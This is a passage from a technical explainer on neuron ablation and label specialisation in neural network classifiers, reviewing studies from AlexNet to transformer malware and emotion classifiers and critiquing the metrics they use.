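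The ski resort column shows accuracy on a balanced two-way test, where guessing scores 50%, rather than recall. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, the drop from 81.4% to 53.5% corresponds to a drop in recall from about 63% to about 7%. Silencing the 20 neurons therefore almost stopped the network from recognising ski resorts.

Overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, but this adds up to about 256 points across the 365 labels. Ski resorts account for about 56 of these, so the other labels lost about 200 points in total, or 0.5 each on average. This average could also hide large losses on a few labels, such as other snowy scenes.

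The results were similar for the other labels. Silencing a label's 20 most important neurons reduced its two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average, while silencing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Each label depended on a different combination of neurons, but the combinations overlapped. The neurons that best matched a visual concept were usually important to many labels, and those important to one label or none were harder to interpret.

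Adversarial attacks provide further evidence for the ablation rankings without setting any neuron to zero. These attacks make tiny changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it. In 1,000 attacked images, the neurons whose peak activations changed most were those that ablation had identified as important for the original label or the wrong one. For example, an attack that changed the predicted label from ski resort to bedroom weakened the detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those for beds, people's heads and sofas.

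### Labels that improve

Silencing a neuron can also increase accuracy on some labels. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons to recognise digits, and it reached 94.6% accuracy. Because the network is small, silencing one neuron in the first layer can do far more damage than in AlexNet.

| Neuron silenced | Change in overall accuracy | Effect on individual digits |
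|---|---|---|
| 12 | −44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 lose over 80 points each, 6 and 8 about 30 |
| 3 | −25.4 points | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 19 | −11.6 points | 1 loses far more than any other digit |

Removing a neuron can raise a label's recall because the network assigns each image only one label. If a neuron raises the logit for 3, silencing it can correct some 5s that the network had mistaken for 3s. But higher recall doesn't always mean the network has become better at recognising a label. A network that labelled every image 5 would have perfect recall for 5. Checking precision would show whether the damaged network was just predicting the label more often.

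Zhou and colleagues also saw small gains on some scene labels that had no obvious connection to what the silenced neuron detected. More recently, Kawamura and colleagues silenced 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz in an audio model, and accuracy improved on country and pop. Such gains offset losses on other labels, which is another reason overall accuracy can stay almost the same.

Meyes and colleagues also silenced neurons in pairs. With one pair silenced, the network misclassified more than half of all sixes, even though it had classified the same images correctly when either neuron was silenced alone. Much of these neurons' effect on that label therefore appeared only when both were silenced. Silencing a pair could also improve accuracy by more than the sum of the separate gains. Silencing two other neurons separately improved accuracy on fives by 3.1 and 0.5 points, but silencing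 both improved it by 5.2.

In 20 more trained copies of the network, the effect of silencing a neuron varied more from neuron to neuron for the digits 1 and 4 than for 2. This suggests that 1 and 4 tend to depend on fewer neurons, though the pattern differed considerably between copies.

Ablation without retraining shows what the existing network uses, so even after a large drop in accuracy, other neurons may be able to take over if the network is retrained. Meyes and colleagues silenced a quarter of the channels in either of the two most important layers of VGG-19, a larger ImageNet classifier. After one further pass through the training data, the network's top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if its label is among the five most probable, was within one point of the original.

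### Whether networks need to learn selectivity

Ablation can't show whether a network would have done just as well if it had never developed selective neurons, because the rest of the network learned to work with them. Morcos and Matthew Leavitt tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = −Σ y(c) log ŷ(c) − α × μ

The sum is the usual classification loss, where y(c) is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and ŷ(c) is the predicted probability of label *c*. The last term contains μ, the mean class selectivity index. The researchers averaged the index over the neurons in each layer and then over layers, so that wide layers didn't dominate. They left out the output layer because it has to be selective to classify inputs. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

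In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, setting α to −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty, while stronger penalties lowered accuracy. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, a 2.5-fold reduction in selectivity had no effect on accuracy, and a 20-fold reduction lowered it by only about two points.

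Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest strength tested. At an α of 5, the accuracy of ResNet18 fell to about 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty by shifting its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons, so the researchers searched for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the network had not merely shifted its selectivity to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective combinations changed little.

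The results show that a network can reach normal overall accuracy even when its neurons are much less selective. They don't show how evenly the labels depend on those neurons, because the study didn't silence neurons and measure the effect on each label. A label can also depend on a neuron that has a low selectivity index.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked the class selectivity of neurons in ResNet-50 as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks of layers during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last.

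Strongly penalising selectivity in the first three blocks from the start of training, with α at −20, reduced accuracy, which didn't recover while the penalty remained. The same penalty had little effect if it began after one to five epochs. A network penalised for only the first four epochs caught up by epoch 20. Increasing selectivity during these early epochs also reduced accuracy.

Suppressing or increasing selectivity from the start of training also made the network predict a few labels too often during the first epochs.

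Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons in early layers provide a crude shortcut to the right label, which later layers can use before they learn anything better. As evidence, they found that early and late layers represented images much more similarly at the start of training than later. They did not establish why losing the shortcut harms training.

In the fully trained network, the effect of ablation again depended on depth. In the first three blocks, silencing the most selective neurons first reduced overall accuracy less than silencing neurons in random order, but in the last block it reduced accuracy more.

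### Large weights and strong responses

Two studies from 2026 examine other common signs that a neuron is important. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" to mean a single weight, which is one connection between neurons in the usual sense. They studied LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 labels.

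They ranked the weights by absolute size and by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top 10% of the two rankings shared at most about a quarter of their weights, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues caution that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by barely more than noise. Some of the disagreement may therefore be measurement error.

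Adding the same small amount to the largest tenth of weights in ResNet-18 at once lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. When Chen and colleagues permanently removed the largest tenth, 20 epochs of retraining didn't restore accuracy. Most of this lasting loss came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing other bands of large weights.

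The results don't contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that the sum of a neuron's absolute weights helped predict both overall damage and the largest class accuracy drop. That sum covers a whole neuron rather than a single connection. Chen and colleagues report only overall accuracy. On Mini-ImageNet, removing a weight that lowered one label's accuracy by 10 points and left the others unchanged would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points, so their ranking could miss it.

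*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares labels in ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find recurring patterns, or modes, in the network's activations and in its neurons' contributions to the output. They then silenced modes associated with one label and compared the effect on that label with the effect on another label chosen at random, using ten images of each.

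In the deeper half of the transformer, the activation modes matched the labels more closely than the contribution modes did. But silencing activation modes there harmed the other labels more than the associated label. The researchers conclude that the features most active for a label in these layers can work against that label. This differs from AlexNet, where high selectivity was a useful sign that some label needed a neuron.

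## Specialised and shared neurons

Few neurons matter for only one label or equally for all labels, so specialisation is a matter of degree. Researchers can measure it by comparing the lists of top neurons for different labels, or by silencing the neurons on each label's list and recording how much performance drops on every label. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about how specialised the neurons in the same network are.

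### Overlap between two labels' lists

Suppose two labels each have a list of their top *k* neurons, and *m* neurons appear on both lists. The Jaccard index divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either:

J = m / (2k − m)

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for lists with no shared neurons to 1 for identical lists. If two lists of *k* neurons were picked at random from a layer of *D* neurons, each neuron on one list would have a *k*/*D* chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap would be *k*²/*D*. For the earlier example of random top-100 lists from 768 neurons, this gives an expected 13 shared neurons and a Jaccard index of 0.07.

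The overlap in this example has a standard deviation of about three neurons, so roughly one random pair in 40 or 50 will share 20 or more. A part-of-speech task with 44 labels has 946 pairs of labels, and about 20 of them would share that many by chance. The overlap of the most similar pair in a large task is therefore weak evidence of sharing beyond chance.

*D* should also include only the neurons that could have appeared on the lists. If 468 of the 768 neurons never activate, the overlap expected by chance is 100²/300, or about 33.

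The Jaccard index is low whenever one list is much longer than the other. If all 10 neurons in one list also appear in a list of 100, the index is only 0.1. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) compared sets of weights rather than neurons, and also divided the overlap by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1 in this case. One of the paper's networks used 3.8 times as many weights for multiplication as for addition, so the Jaccard index for the two operations could not have exceeded 0.26, even if multiplication had used every weight that addition used.

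All these figures depend on *k*. Correlating two labels' scores across all neurons, as Xin and colleagues did, avoids choosing a cutoff. To get a rough idea of sharing across all labels at once, one can compare the lengths of the lists with the number of neurons the whole task needs, as was done for XLNet and BERT.

### The cross-effect matrix

Overlap shows which neurons a ranking selects for both of two labels. To test whether the network needs those neurons for both, researchers can silence the neurons on one label's list, record the drop in accuracy for every label, and repeat this for each list. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each silenced list and a column for each label. The diagonal holds each label's accuracy drop when the neurons on its own list are silenced.

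Specialisation means that each diagonal entry is the largest in its row and its column. Within a row, silencing the neurons on one label's list should reduce that label's accuracy more than any other label's. Within a column, a label should lose more accuracy when its own list is silenced than when any other label's list is. The column comparison is needed because some labels lose accuracy after almost any ablation. Silencing the same number of random neurons gives a baseline for each column.

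A simple score for one row is (d − o)/d, where *d* is the loss on the target label and *o* is the average loss on the others. It is 1 when *o* is zero and 0 when *o* equals *d*. In the emotion experiments by Haider and colleagues, the neurons with the highest mean activation in GPT-2 score 0.86 and the elastic-net probe's neurons in Llama score 0.05.

### When lists and effects disagree

Here is an invented network whose lists don't overlap but whose effects spread. All photographs with the same label produce the same activations.

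| Neuron | Weights for cat, dog, truck | Activation on cats | On dogs | On trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top neuron is 1 for cat, 2 for dog and 3 for truck, so the top-1 lists don't overlap. A cat photograph has logits of 13 for cat, 12 for dog and 10 for truck. Silencing neuron 1 changes these to 4, 6 and 10, and the network predicts truck. For a dog photograph, silencing neuron 1 changes the logits from 12, 13 and 10 to 6, 9 and 10, so the network also predicts truck. Neurons 1 and 2 both help to distinguish animals from trucks, and the network needs both to label either animal correctly.

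In another invented network, the lists overlap heavily but each label depends on a different neuron.

| Neuron | Weights for cat, dog, truck | Activation on cats | On dogs | On trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 3, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each label's top three neurons include neurons 1 and 2, so any two lists share two of their three members and have a Jaccard index of 0.5. If the layer had 95 more neurons, all with weights of zero, two random lists of three would share 0.09 neurons on average. But neurons 1 and 2 raise every logit equally, so silencing them changes no prediction. Silencing all three neurons on the cat list gives a cat photograph logits of 0 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, so the network predicts dog. Its predictions for photographs of dogs and trucks don't change.

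The cross-effect matrices show accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| List silenced | No overlap: cat | No overlap: dog | No overlap: truck | High overlap: cat | High overlap: dog | High overlap: truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Subtracting each neuron's mean weight would fix the lists with high overlap, because neurons 1 and 2 would drop to zero and each list would have a different neuron at the top. Correcting the weights cannot replace ablation, however, because in the network without overlap the same subtraction would put neuron 3 at the top of all three lists, although silencing it harms only trucks.

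### Shared neurons in an audio model

Kawamura and colleagues measured overlap in a transformer trained to predict hidden parts of unlabelled sound recordings, and compared it with a transformer of the same design trained on labelled sounds. They used the activation-probability entropy described earlier to look for neurons tied to the labels of eight datasets, including languages, emotions, music genres and everyday sounds.

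| Labels | Neurons per label, self-supervised | Neurons per label, supervised | Labels with a neuron, self-supervised | Labels with a neuron, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six languages | 199.2 | 106.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten music genres | 70.2 | 48.1 | 100% | 75% |
| Speakers by gender and nationality | 28.7 | 8.4 | 100% | 49% |
| Average of eight datasets | 101.7 | 55.2 | 100% | 87% |

Kawamura and colleagues suggest that training on a fixed set of labels may stop a network from developing neurons for other categories. But the counts do not show that the self-supervised model's neurons are more specialised. Each model has 36,864 neurons, and for languages the method keeps at most the 1% with the lowest entropy, or about 370. The self-supervised model's six lists of about 199 neurons have 1,195 entries in total, so each neuron kept must appear, on average, on at least three of the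 six lists. The supervised model's lists are shorter either because fewer neurons passed the frequency cutoff or because each neuron passed it for fewer languages.

What the labels share often has a plausible acoustic explanation:

- Female speakers in one dataset shared neurons mainly with female speakers in another, and male speakers with male speakers. The supervised model showed almost no such sharing.
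- Notes in the same octave shared neurons across two synthesiser datasets, in both models, and most clearly for very low and very high notes.
- Anger and happiness, two high-arousal emotions, shared more neurons than most pairs. Disgust, fear, neutral speech and sadness formed another group, although psychologists usually class fear as high-arousal too.
- German and English shared many neurons, as did French, Italian, Spanish and Russian. Similar vowels in related languages could explain most of this, but Russian is not a Romance language.
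- Trains shared more neurons with wind than with trains in another dataset, perhaps because the train recordings contain wind noise. Coughs shared more with dogs than with other coughs.

Classical music and jazz shared 26 neurons, about twice as many as two lists of average length would share if drawn at random from the roughly 370 candidates (about 13). This overlap is much less striking than a comparison with all 36,864 neurons would suggest.

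The ablations give mixed evidence that the model needs these neurons. Silencing 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed the others only slightly, as one would expect of shared neurons. Silencing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. For music, Kawamura and colleagues report the gains on country and pop mentioned earlier but no loss on classical or jazz, both of which the intact model classified perfectly. The music experiment therefore shows that the neurons affect genre predictions, but not that the model needs them to recognise classical music or jazz.

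### Weights that only one label needs

Two labels can use the same neuron through different weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore looked for specialised weights. They froze a trained network and gave each weight a score *l*, which sets the probability σ(l) of keeping it, where σ is the sigmoid function. They then trained the scores, switching weights on and off at random according to these probabilities, to minimise

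task loss + α Σ l

The penalty lowers every score, so a weight stays only if the task needs it. At the end, only the weights with a probability above one half were kept.

To find the weights needed for only one label, researchers trained a mask over a network's weights on CIFAR-10, leaving out all images with that label. They compared the result with a control mask trained on all ten labels. They used the control mask for the output layer in both cases so that the left-out label kept its final connections. In each of the convolutional networks they tested, including a 110-layer ResNet, accuracy fell sharply on the left-out label and only slightly on the others. When airplanes were left out, the network mistook them for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

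The method probably exaggerates specialisation. Training the mask protects only nine of the ten labels. It may even selectively remove weights that support the tenth, because a network that never predicts "airplane" makes fewer mistakes on images without airplanes. Still, if the ten labels shared all their weights, no mask could damage one label so much and the rest so little.

Another experiment shows that separate weights can perform the same function. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. They then removed all the weights needed for one of the sums. The table shows accuracy for a feedforward network and for an LSTM.

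| Weights removed | First sum, feedforward | Second sum, feedforward | First sum, LSTM | Second sum, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Needed for first sum | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Needed for second sum | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The largest entries in the cross-effect matrix are on the diagonal, although both sets of weights perform addition. The networks learned the same operation twice, apparently because the inputs and outputs took different routes. A cross-effect matrix can therefore show that two labels use separate parts of a network, but not that they need different kinds of processing.

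### Faces and objects

Face recognition is the best-known case of specialisation for a visual category in the brain. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects largely separated the two tasks, even though nothing in their design encouraged this. Silencing the units that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition more than object recognition, and silencing the units that mattered most for objects did the reverse. Each task covers many labels, so this specialisation is coarser than specialisation for a single label.

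*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* found something similar in a network trained without labels. The more strongly an image category activated the face-selective units, the more silencing those units reduced recognition of that category, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.61 depending on how the researchers chose the units. Silencing the face-selective units in the first five layers also sharply reduced the sixth layer's response to faces relative to other categories. The units in different layers therefore form a connected pathway. The graded damage fits a continuum better than a division into face units and other units.

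### Double dissociation

The results for faces and objects form a double dissociation, a pattern long used as evidence for specialisation in the brain. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber defined it in 1955 as a pair of patients with injuries in different places, each of whom fails a task that the other can do. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) distinguishes two conclusions that researchers might draw from this pattern. Localisation means that a task depends on one region and not on others, and dedication means that a region serves one task and not others. In a sensitivity matrix, localisation is a property of a label's column, while dedication, which a specialised neuron requires, is a property of a neuron's row.

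Suppose silencing one set of neurons harms a classifier's performance on cats but not dogs, and silencing another set does the reverse. Concluding from this that each set is specialised takes several steps.

If silencing certain neurons in an artificial network makes it worse at recognising a class, it is fairly safe to infer that the class depends on them, because researchers can silence exactly the neurons they choose. The evidence for independence is weaker when silencing does no damage, because other neurons may act as a backup. For example, the network may use the cat neurons to recognise dogs but manage without them. Meyes and colleagues had to silence a pair of neurons together before most sixes became unrecognisable to their network.

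The reversal is supposed to rule out a difference in difficulty. If accuracy fell only on cats, cats might just be harder to recognise, and any damage might affect them first. But Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that two tasks can reverse their order even if both depend on a single resource. Suppose that mild damage anywhere lowers accuracy to 70% on cats and 95% on dogs, while severe damage lowers it to 50% and 10%. Comparing one mildly damaged network with one severely damaged network would show a double dissociation. The problem is visible in the columns of the cross-effect matrix, where accuracy on cats falls more after the severe damage that supposedly targeted dogs than after the mild damage that supposedly targeted cats.

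Even a genuine double dissociation concerns only the two labels tested. If disrupting a set of neurons impairs classification of cats but not dogs, it may also impair classification of lions. In a classifier with 365 scene labels, testing two leaves the other 363 unexamined. Teuber's evidence on vision and touch had the same limit, because it did not cover hearing.

### A network without modules

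David Plaut's 1995 experiments are the standard challenge to inferring separate modules from a double dissociation. Plaut damaged a small network that read words by way of their meanings. As Bullinaria describes it, the network learned 40 words, each with a meaning represented as a pattern over 98 units. Concrete words had more active meaning units than abstract ones. A group of "clean-up" units helped the network turn an approximate meaning into an exact one.

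Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete ones. Concrete words relied more on the clean-up units because their meanings were richer, but neither set of connections was a module for one type of word. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that random damage to either location could also produce either deficit.

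Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layer. They trained it from ten random starting points, made ten copies of each trained network, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Removing connections from letters to meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but in some copies it harmed concrete words more, at every level of damage. Removing connections among the meaning units produced only the deficit for concrete words.

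This result depends partly on a lenient criterion: Malharin and colleagues counted a network as evidence if it did worse on one type of word than on the other, even when both had deteriorated. Among 100 randomly damaged copies, a few are likely to go against the trend by chance. Searching thousands of neurons for those whose damage reduces accuracy on a given label can also produce chance results, so researchers should select the neurons using one set of images and measure the effect of damaging them on another.

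Bullinaria accepts Plaut's results but disputes their implications. The two locations contribute differently to the two types of word, so whether they count as modules is mostly a question of terminology. In large networks that spread every task over many units, Bullinaria and Nick Chater had generally found only single dissociations, in which items that follow a rule survive damage better than exceptions. Small networks also produced double dissociations, because a single unit could carry a large enough share of a task to act as a module. To avoid this, Bullinaria recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had ten units each, as did one layer of the digit network that Meyes and colleagues studied.

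Bullinaria also found that, even in large networks, frequent exceptions and rare rule-following items can doubly dissociate when damage is spread across the whole network, because frequency and regularity protect items in different ways. The labels in a classifier often differ in both respects. Comparing labels with similar numbers of training examples and similar accuracy would make it less likely that these differences explain a double dissociation.

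### Transistors for single games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari console and disabled 3,510 of its transistors one at a time. After each change, they checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

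Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some were necessary only for *Donkey Kong* and others only for *Space Invaders*, which is a double dissociation between games. But no transistor is specialised for a game. Transistors form parts of simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, and disabling one can stop a single game if only that game uses the circuit. Jonas and Kording call the conclusion that some transistors are specific to one game "grossly misleading" and doubt that the pattern would extend to other games.

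They also say the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. A classifier's labels are more like games than single operations. The AlexNet neuron whose loss harms "youth hostel" and "bedroom" responds to beds, so calling it a youth-hostel neuron would be the same kind of mistake.

The chip example is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that removing a neuron harms one or a few labels much more than the rest. Researchers can test every label because a classifier has a fixed list of them, whereas the chip can run games that nobody tried. If removing a neuron harms only one of 365 labels on a large set of new images, the neuron is specialised in this sense, whatever it detects. The result may not hold for different images, and it does not explain how the network recognises the label.

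Davies argues that double dissociation supports separate systems to the extent that they explain the data better than the alternatives do, and work on network models has revealed more of those alternatives. Critics often object that double dissociation doesn't logically entail separate systems, but Davies replies that researchers never needed it to, since scientific evidence doesn't entail theories. Chater is more sceptical, concluding that double dissociation can't, in general, reliably reveal cognitive structure. But he allows that particular deficits can count against particular models, and notes that even a single dissociation in reading has been hard to reproduce in some networks.

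Researchers can test several alternatives on the same artificial network. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) warns that single lesions can mislead, including those in double dissociations, and recommends artificial networks because researchers can measure their activity and damage precisely. For tests of a label's neurons, the most useful additions are the full cross-effect matrix, random controls of the same size, and ablations of pairs or groups.

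### Many subsets carry the same information

Even a well-controlled ablation rests on the assumption that the neuron is the right unit to study. One reason to doubt this is redundancy like that found by probing BERT. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer of 30 image classifiers. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a CIFAR-10 probe using a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in that layer came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe using all of them.

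They define redundancy as the largest share of neurons that can be discarded at random while keeping a chosen proportion of the accuracy. The table instead gives the share of neurons that must remain to keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10, 10 labels | Pets, 37 labels | CIFAR-100, 100 labels | Flowers, 102 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
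| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Tasks with more labels generally needed more neurons, though the pets task needed no more than CIFAR-10. Redundancy decreased when Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers, and a version with only eight neurons in that layer needed more than 90% of them. Dropout and a penalty on correlated neurons made almost no difference to redundancy, which is surprising because dropout should encourage a network to keep copies of its information.

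Principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, offer a partial explanation. Random subsets containing more than about 20% of ResNet50's neurons did about as well as the same number of top principal components, so they captured nearly as much useful variation as any set of that size could.

These results concern what a new probe can read, so they are compatible with large losses after ablation. Redundancy also does not protect all labels equally. Nanda and colleagues measured the Gini index of per-label accuracy, which is 0 when every label has the same accuracy and approaches 1 when a few labels account for nearly all of it. The index rose in every network and dataset they examined as they removed neurons, so the losses fell mainly on a few labels.

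### Directions and sparse features

The neuron may also be the wrong unit of analysis, because a network can represent a label as a direction, which is a particular combination of neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. These features interfere with one another, but this does little harm if only a few are present at once.

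Superposition can make neurons look specialised when the labels are in fact represented symmetrically. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, represent three labels:

- cat: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- truck: (−0.5, −0.87)

These are three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. Each arrow gives both the activations on one label's photographs and the weights for that label, so a cat photograph has a logit of 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the other two labels.

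Silencing neuron 1 turns the cat activations into (0, 0), so all three logits are equal and the network can't identify cats. It still classifies dogs and trucks correctly. Silencing neuron 2 doesn't affect the classification of cats but makes dogs and trucks indistinguishable. These ablations suggest that cat has a specialised neuron and that dog and truck share one, although rotating the three arrows together would give a different label the specialised neuron. Removing a label's own direction from the activations, instead of a neuron, shows that the three labels are symmetric. All three logits become equal for inputs with that label, and the network still classifies inputs with the other two labels correctly.

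In real networks, the neuron axes differ from randomly rotated ones. Zhou and colleagues found that silencing neurons damaged particular labels more than removing random directions did, and Nanda and colleagues found that random subsets of neurons worked much better for probes than random projections of the same size. Individual neurons are therefore better units than arbitrary directions, but well-chosen directions may be better still.

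Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for such directions. Researchers can rank the resulting features for each label, silence them and build a cross-effect matrix, as they would with neurons. They should run this test even on a feature that responds mainly to one label, because other labels may depend on it more, as in the deeper layers of the vision transformer described earlier.

The size of the autoencoder also affects how much labels appear to share. Two random lists of 100 features from an autoencoder with 24,576 have 0.4 in common on average, compared with 13 for two random lists of 100 neurons from a layer of 768. A larger autoencoder may also divide one broad feature into several narrow ones, which lengthens a label's list. Labels can therefore seem to share less when researchers switch from neurons to features, even if the network treats them the same way.

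## Uneven effects across labels in transformer classifiers

SYNAPSE, which Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues published in March 2026, ranks and silences neurons label by label in transformers that classify text and computer activity. After silencing, one of these models had an F1 of 0.923 on one label and 0.000 on another. Specialised neurons could explain this gap, but so could several faults in how an ablation is set up and measured.

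### Five models and eleven labels

Four of the models detect malware from system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. The task comes from *Transfer Learning in Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Malware Detection* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024), which used recordings from a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, running as a radio sensor. Each recording has one of five labels, either Normal or the name of the malware that was active. Bashlite recruits devices into a botnet, TheTick lets an attacker control a device remotely, Bdvl hides itself and steals passwords, and RansomwarePoC encrypts files. BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT read at most 512 tokens of a recording, while BigBird and Longformer read 4,096, or about one second of activity.

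The fifth model is a BERT trained on GoEmotions, a collection of texts with 28 emotion labels. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues kept only texts labelled anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise, and took whichever of those six labels had the largest logit as the prediction.

All five models place a classification token at the start of the input, and the last layer's activations at that token feed the output layer. SYNAPSE records the token's activations after every layer. This gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 neurons, or half as many in DistilBERT, which has six layers. SYNAPSE then ranks the neurons by the absolute weights of a linear probe, once globally and once for each label. It sets a chosen share of the top neurons to zero while the model classifies test examples. The rankings come from a separate split of the data, so the examples used to measure the effect are not also used to choose the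 neurons.

### Gradual decline overall, sharp drops for some labels

Silencing neurons by the global ranking had little effect at first. BERT's weighted F1 was the same with 30% of its neurons (about 2,760) silenced as with none. BigBird's score fell gradually to about 0.5 with half its neurons silenced. That is above the roughly 0.2 expected from random guessing among five equally common labels, though Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. The emotion model's score fell from 0.860 to 0.300 with 60% silenced, also above the 0.17 expected from guessing among six labels.

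Silencing neurons according to the per-label rankings affected some labels much more than others. The table gives F1 for individual malware labels, which the paper numbers from 0 to 4.

| Model | Weighted F1, intact | Label 2 after silencing | Other labels after silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.683 | 0.000 | 0.923 for label 3, 0.167 for label 0 |
| DistilBERT | 0.608 | 0.730 | Complete collapse for label 3 |
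| BigBird | 0.831 | 0.000 | 0.000 for label 4, stable only for label 1 |
| Longformer | 0.852 | 0.588 | More even decline than in the other models |

An intact model's overall score didn't predict how well it would maintain its scores on individual labels. BigBird was among the best intact models, but its scores on two labels fell to zero, while DistilBERT, the worst intact model, kept the highest score on label 2.

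In most cases, silencing a label's neurons cut its F1 by 50–60% and also harmed other labels. But silencing 40% of the neurons, chosen by TheTick's ranking, reduced TheTick's F1 to zero with little effect on the other labels. RansomwarePoC was hard to damage, whichever label's neurons were silenced.

Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues conclude that the models spread information over "broad, overlapping neuron subsets", but specialise unevenly, so that some labels depend on a small set of critical neurons. These two claims need separate evidence. Overlap is unavoidable when lists are this long. Two random lists that each hold 40% of the neurons share 40% of their members, and five such lists together cover 92% of all neurons. And 40% of the 9,216 neurons is almost 3,700, which is not a small set. TheTick may well depend on only a few of them, but the experiment doesn't show which.

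### Labels that were unequal from the start

Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues do not report each label's score before silencing, so a score of zero afterwards means little. The 2024 study reports these baselines for its own BigBird model.

| Label | Recall of intact BigBird |
|---|---|
| Bdvl | 99% |
| RansomwarePoC | 97% |
| Bashlite | 89% |
| Normal | 88% |
| TheTick | 60% |

That model mistook 35% of TheTick recordings for normal activity. If the SYNAPSE models had the same weakness, their accuracy before ablation was lower on TheTick than on the other labels, and many TheTick recordings were probably close to the boundary with Normal, where a small disturbance is enough to change the prediction. TheTick also lost accuracy when SYNAPSE silenced the neurons ranked highest for other labels, which suggests that almost any ablation would reduce accuracy on this label.

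The small effect on other labels is suspicious too. Suppose a perfect classifier has ten test recordings of each label, and silencing makes it misclassify all ten from TheTick. If all ten are assigned to one other label, that label's F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. If they are spread evenly over the other four, each label's F1 falls to 0.89. So TheTick's F1 could drop to zero with little effect on the other labels only if TheTick had few test recordings or the intact model already got many of them wrong.

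BERT's zero for label 2 may have been there before any neurons were silenced. In another of the paper's experiments, BERT has exactly its baseline weighted F1 of 0.6834 and an accuracy of 76%. A gap this large is typical of a model that misses one label completely. For example, a classifier whose only error was to assign every example of one label, making up 24% of the test set, to another label, making up 20%, would have an accuracy of 76% and a weighted F1 of 0.685. Only the intact model's per-label scores could confirm this inference, which rests on two overall scores.

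### The default label

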